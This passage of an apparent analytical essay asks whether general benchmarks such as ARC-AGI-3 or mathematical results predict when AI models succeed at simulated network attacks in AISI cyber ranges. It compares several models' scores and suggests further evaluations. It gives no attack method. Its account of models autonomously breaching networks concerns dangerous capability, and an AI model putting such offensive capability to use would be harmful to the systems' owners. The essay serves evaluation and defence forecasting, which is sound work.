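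The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the ECI ranking from Hong. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

In the Zero Energy row, adaptability predicted the result better than depth did. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown considerable depth by settling an old mathematical conjecture, but it scored far below GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and never solved the network, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time. ARC-AGI-3 and the network plausibly require some of the same skills, since in both a model has to explore an unfamiliar system and work out for itself what its actions do.

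The two models' scores were much closer on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates everyday software. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster tracking that score would have seen modest progress while success on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%.

These numbers are weaker evidence for adaptability than they seem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because of its harness. GPT-6 Astra had also improved at hacking specifically. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. In Irregular's tests, it solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor. That improvement could explain the Zero Energy result without any general gain in adaptability.

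A forecaster who had treated GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematical result as a warning about Zero Energy would have been wrong about that model, but the next model succeeded two months later. Depth was worse at identifying which model could carry out the attack, but it may have given more notice. A signal that comes slightly early is more useful to people preparing defences than one that arrives with the danger.

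The Last Ones is a counterexample, because Mythos Preview completed that attack while official ARC-AGI-3 scores were still below 1%. It would be a stronger one if Mythos Preview had a verified score, since the low scores belonged to other models. Mythos Preview might have scored much higher, especially in a harness that preserved its reasoning.

The two results are compatible if adaptability matters more on some networks than on others. Well-practised techniques might be enough for The Last Ones, which has a planted route in, whereas a model had to find its own way into Zero Energy. This explanation is reasonable, but it was formed after the results were known, and results from only a few models aren't enough to test it.

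The table can test very little. No model has a result on both networks, and more than half of the general scores are missing. Only three models have results on Zero Energy, and only the oldest of them failed. A benchmark unrelated to hacking would rank that model last one time in three by chance, and a benchmark on which each new release scores higher would always rank it last. ARC Prize, AISI and METR also use different harnesses, so the same model may perform well below its best in one column and near it in another.

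AISI could learn more by running older models on the newer network. Claude Opus 5 would be a good choice because it comes from a different developer and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos Preview would be another, if ARC Prize also tested it on ARC-AGI-3. If, among models with similar mathematics scores, the more adaptable ones succeeded on Zero Energy and the less adaptable ones failed, the evidence for adaptability as a predictor would no longer come only from two OpenAI models released less than two months apart. If hacking scores predicted the results equally well, forecasters would not need the ARC-AGI-3 games.
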